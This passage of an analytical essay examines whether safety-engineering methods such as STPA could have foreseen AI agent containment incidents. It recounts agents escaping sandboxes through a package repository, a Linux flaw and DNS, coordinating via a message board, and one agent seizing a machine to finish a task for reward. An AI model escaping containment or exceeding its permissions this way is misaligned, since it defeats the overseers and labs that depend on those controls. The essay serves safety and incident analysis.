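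That entry is one of 35. Others cover people who trust a system too much, would lose something by stopping it, assume a colleague will deal with the problem, or have grown used to harmless alarms. The list is so broad that a reader could match almost any late response to an entry, so finding a match afterwards is weak evidence of foresight.

The list may still be useful, because similar lapses keep occurring. Alderson's post comparing the two companies' accounts quotes Anthropic's admission that when automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives. But labs knew about this kind of lapse without STPA. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reported that users of its coding tool approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as they received more of them.

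The match on missing feedback is closer. About six weeks after an internal team saw the message board, news of it had still not reached the leaders who needed it. But Carlucci and colleagues were mainly concerned with the delay of about half an hour before a human review. Faster review would not have helped at OpenAI, because the information had to pass from one group of staff to another.

Their finding about sandbox rules is harder to check against events, because it concerns public documents. OpenAI had included the repository's internet connection in the design, so it did not come from exceptions piling up unnoticed, as they feared. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service. This suggests that some responsibilities were unclear, but only those for responding to an incident. Irregular's case is a better match, because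 neither the testing company nor its customer had made sure that the environment was offline, though neither study modelled an outside testing company.

The AI Security Institute's case is probably the best match. One of the eight hazards that Carlucci and colleagues list is that safeguards do not match the capabilities of the model in use. The constraint they derive from it requires the organisation to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. A team that had adopted this constraint would have had to review its decision to allow internet access whenever it tested a stronger model.

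### Why neither study named the repository

Carlucci and colleagues came close to covering the repository, but their FRAM model treated infrastructure, including the agent's network access, as stable background, and they discarded the pattern about infrastructure decay.

Keeping the discarded pattern might not have led Carlucci and colleagues to the repository's internet connection, which was working as designed, but it would have suited another weakness, the failure to patch software. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), by a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the repository without patching a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks. On 19 July, agents used a public Linux flaw to take control of the machine that ran the repository. Carlucci and colleagues had classed the pattern as standard software maintenance, which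 includes keeping servers patched.

Treating these omissions as failed predictions would be unfair. Carlucci and colleagues modelled an agent that writes code for a lab's engineers, but the containment incidents happened in training and in tests of hacking ability. They also kept their diagrams deliberately simple and advised labs to check each finding against their real architecture.

The scenarios about stored credentials and misdirected stop orders suggest that STPA can detect this kind of component, because in them analysts reached ordinary infrastructure by tracing a command. STPA is less helpful for finding a server that no command depends on.

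The coarse level of detail explains more. A diagram that broke sandboxing into parts would have had to show how software gets into the sandbox. Carlucci and colleagues could have included a package repository even if no document mentioned one, because they allowed themselves to assume universal industry practices. Package repository servers are common, and Horatau observes that fetching packages from the internet is "the entire job" of one.

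Even with this repository in the diagram, outsiders could not have known that agents could write to it or that many runs shared a credential, the details that made it dangerous. They could have asked about both, but only OpenAI could have answered.

Both companies believed the environment at Irregular was offline, so more information would not have solved the problem there. An analyst who drew the diagram from either company's records would have shown the connection as closed. STPA could have helped, because an analyst working through its questions about feedback would ask how anyone knows the connection is closed. The main obstacle was probably the level of detail in the repository's case and, at Irregular, that nobody had checked the setting.

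### Whether an ordinary security review would have found it

Many security specialists think nobody needed a special method to find the repository. Horatau points out that engineers have struggled with sandboxes for over thirty years. Makers of modern web browsers assume an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, so they add further barriers to limit the damage. *Помилка OpenAI призвела до злому Hugging Face на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, includes similar reactions. Dan Guido, the founder of the security firm Trail of Bits, called the incident a failure of containment, and the security researcher Martin Boone thought it looked like human error. The article argues that putting a package installer in a sandbox is risky.

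The Stack, a technology news site, reported a more specific criticism from Keirstead, who thinks agents should have to request packages from an outside operator. The operator would put the packages in a location that agents could read from but not write to. Keirstead also asked why OpenAI had not used a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction.

Keirstead's design is good. Agents could not have left each other messages in a read-only store, and a diode that only let data in would have stopped their requests from getting out. The design would be less convenient, because somebody would have to choose and deliver the packages. But he goes too far when he suggests that nobody was monitoring the environment, since a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June.

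The critics' strongest point is that a reviewer who listed the sandbox's exits would have had only one to examine. Green describes the repository as the only way out that OpenAI's network rules permitted. A fault tree could also have pointed to the repository, if the analyst had seriously considered that it might be misused, not only used to fetch packages.

It is less clear that a review would have led OpenAI to change the design. OpenAI's engineers knew the repository was connected to the internet, because they had installed it to fetch packages. They had weighed security against convenience based on their understanding of the threat at the time. Horatau writes that most mid-size organisations would recognise the same failures in their own systems. He means that the failures were ordinary, but if he is right, ordinary reviews often miss or accept them.

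Anthropic's account from May treats an agent's environment as one of the main ways to limit the damage it can do. The account covers the company's chat, coding and office products, but the failures came from outside evaluations. Security reviewers can miss a source of failure by leaving it out of their review, and an STPA analyst can do the same when she draws the system boundary.

Events in September give another reason for doubt. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI carried out what it calls a deep architectural security assessment of its research environment, with help from its own models. Green reports that OpenAI later paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS, the service that converts website names into numerical addresses, to reach a chatbot on the internet. Almost every network relies on DNS. Even if the assessment did not cover that training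 run, OpenAI had just learned how dangerous ordinary services with outside connections can be, and an agent still found another one.

There is also no simple rule about where reviewers should look, because flaws have appeared in both custom code and standard products. Forkast reports that in Anthropic's products the standard isolation tools held up and the flaws were in custom code connecting agents to their surroundings. However, Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relays a test in which OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly escaped a virtual machine. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a capable agent. OpenAI's repository was also a standard product.

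Testing the sandbox is the measure most likely to have prevented Irregular's incidents, because even a simple check would have revealed the open connection. Tests against a capable model can also reveal flaws that no diagram shows. According to the description compiled by Carlucci and colleagues, labs were already asking models to analyse weaknesses in their own sandboxes. This did not prevent the incidents, presumably in part because nobody had done it for every environment.

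A sandbox can also pass a test and fail soon afterwards. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt repository failed, but that did not show that every such attempt would fail.

The critics have the better case on how to find the repository, because a security engineer who asked what the sandbox could reach would probably have found it sooner than an analyst who began with losses and hazards. The decision of 27 June is different because the responders had already found the problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

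STPA may also help when a security improvement has side effects. Forkast notes that the boundary around an agent can keep security tools on the host computer from seeing what happens inside. An STPA analyst would have to ask how the staff who monitor the agent will get their information after the boundary is strengthened, whereas a reviewer who only wanted a stronger boundary might welcome the change. Other systematic methods could raise the same question.

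### When the contained system searches for gaps

An AI agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it, so the safeguards influence what it does next. The hazards in STPA's standard examples, such as a wet runway that delays an aircraft's touchdown signal, don't adapt to safeguards in this way.

An agent can do this without wanting to cause harm. During training, OpenAI told one agent to publish a post that showed an exact time on a practice social media site. The site had no setting for the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had more privileges than it needed, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. It received a reward for completing the task. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, calls such an agent an "insider" because of its access and abilities, whatever its intentions.

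STPA's premise that a hazard can arise without anyone intending it therefore still holds. But engineers can no longer assume that fixing one cause of a hazard leaves the others unchanged. Fixing a faulty brake sensor doesn't make a wiring fault elsewhere more likely, but blocking an agent's internet access while leaving it with a task that needs the internet makes the agent more likely to try the package repository. OpenAI's first recorded attempt of this kind, on 8 May, began with such a task.

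Carlucci and colleagues anticipated this in one line of their list, where a blocked system "finds an alternative path" that may defeat safety controls. They traced it to two situations: an engineer changes permissions that were already appropriate, or an agent does not run commands its task requires. They did not apply it to the sandbox. This line is the closest match in the two studies to how agents began to use the repository, and an analyst could have applied it to every restriction in the model.

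FRAM is a poorer fit because it separates doing one's best from working against the controls, and an agent that breaks into a server to finish an impossible task is doing both.

Rare weaknesses also matter more when a model searches for them. OpenAI found that an agent could be more likely to join the message board when its task was harder and when it reasoned for longer. A tester who gives a model an hour may miss a route that the same model would find in a day. STPA's worst-case assumption is an advantage here over methods that rely on failure rates, but it applies only to the parts of the system that the analyst has included in the diagram.

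Combinations of weaknesses are another difficulty. OpenAI warns that agents can join vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into attack paths that people may not notice when they assess each weakness separately. STPA was designed to find dangerous interactions, so it suits this problem in principle, but its third step examines one control action at a time. The analyst has to find the combinations later, when she writes the scenarios. In STPA-Sec, the security version, she also considers hostile causes, but the method does not make her search as persistently as an agent would. To match that persistence, a lab would need to let a capable model attack the environment and then use the results to correct the diagram.

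### Hindsight and the investigation of accidents

The critics of OpenAI's repository wrote after the attack, when they knew which server mattered. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, takes the opposite view, that nobody predicted or could have predicted this behaviour. It argues that engineers can trace every path through traditional software, because the same input always gives the same output, but cannot with an agent.

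Engineers could have seen that the repository was connected to the internet without predicting what an agent would do. The general behaviour was also on public record. Carlucci and colleagues cite an April 2026 report in which Anthropic described how its Mythos Preview model had used a multi-step exploit to gain internet access. By then, labs had good reason to ask what a capable model could reach from its sandbox, though much less reason to expect hundreds of agents to organise themselves through a package server.

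The people who responded to the alert on 27 June also deserve some allowance for hindsight. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But the responders had already diagnosed the problem, so criticizing the decision to continue relies less on hindsight than criticizing the original design.

Hindsight also affects the grades in the table, because anyone who searches about 50 findings and 35 types of scenario for something resembling a known incident is likely to find it. It is fairer to ask what a lab would have done if it had read Carlucci and colleagues' paper in June. They deliberately did not rank their findings, because they had no data on how often each problem occurs, so the lab would have had to choose where to start. It might have appointed an owner for its sandbox rules, and the owner might have asked what the package repository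 could reach. The paper could plausibly have helped in this way, but that depends on several choices left to the reader. At OpenAI, the help would also have come late, because agents had been getting online through the repository since May.

CAST, the STAMP method that Google used to investigate its misnamed cities, partly guards against hindsight bias. The investigator starts with the loss and draws the control structure as it was at the time. For each controller, whether a person or a program, she asks what it was responsible for, what it did, and what information and pressures made that seem reasonable. She then looks for problems that affected several controllers at once, such as poor communication. If she finds that someone "should have known" something, she also has to explain why they did not.

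Mylius lists earlier uses of CAST on the Fukushima nuclear disaster, the Boeing 737 Max and the 2008 financial crisis. He says a company could begin a CAST investigation quickly by reusing the control structure from an existing STPA. How much time this saves depends on the quality of that control structure. Neither of the two published models includes the package repository, so an investigator starting from either would have to add it before analysing how OpenAI's agents got out.

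OpenAI's technical report gives a detailed sequence of events, lessons and remedies, but it is not a CAST study and contains little about how the decisions looked to the people who made them. A CAST investigator would ask the on-call staff why they thought the run could continue, and the team that saw the message board in May whom they told. She would also ask what the leaders believed about the rebuilt repository when cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the processes and working practices that shaped its response. If the company publishes the staff's reasoning, outside investigators could use it to test whether the pressures and missing feedback described in the STPA studies were among the causes.
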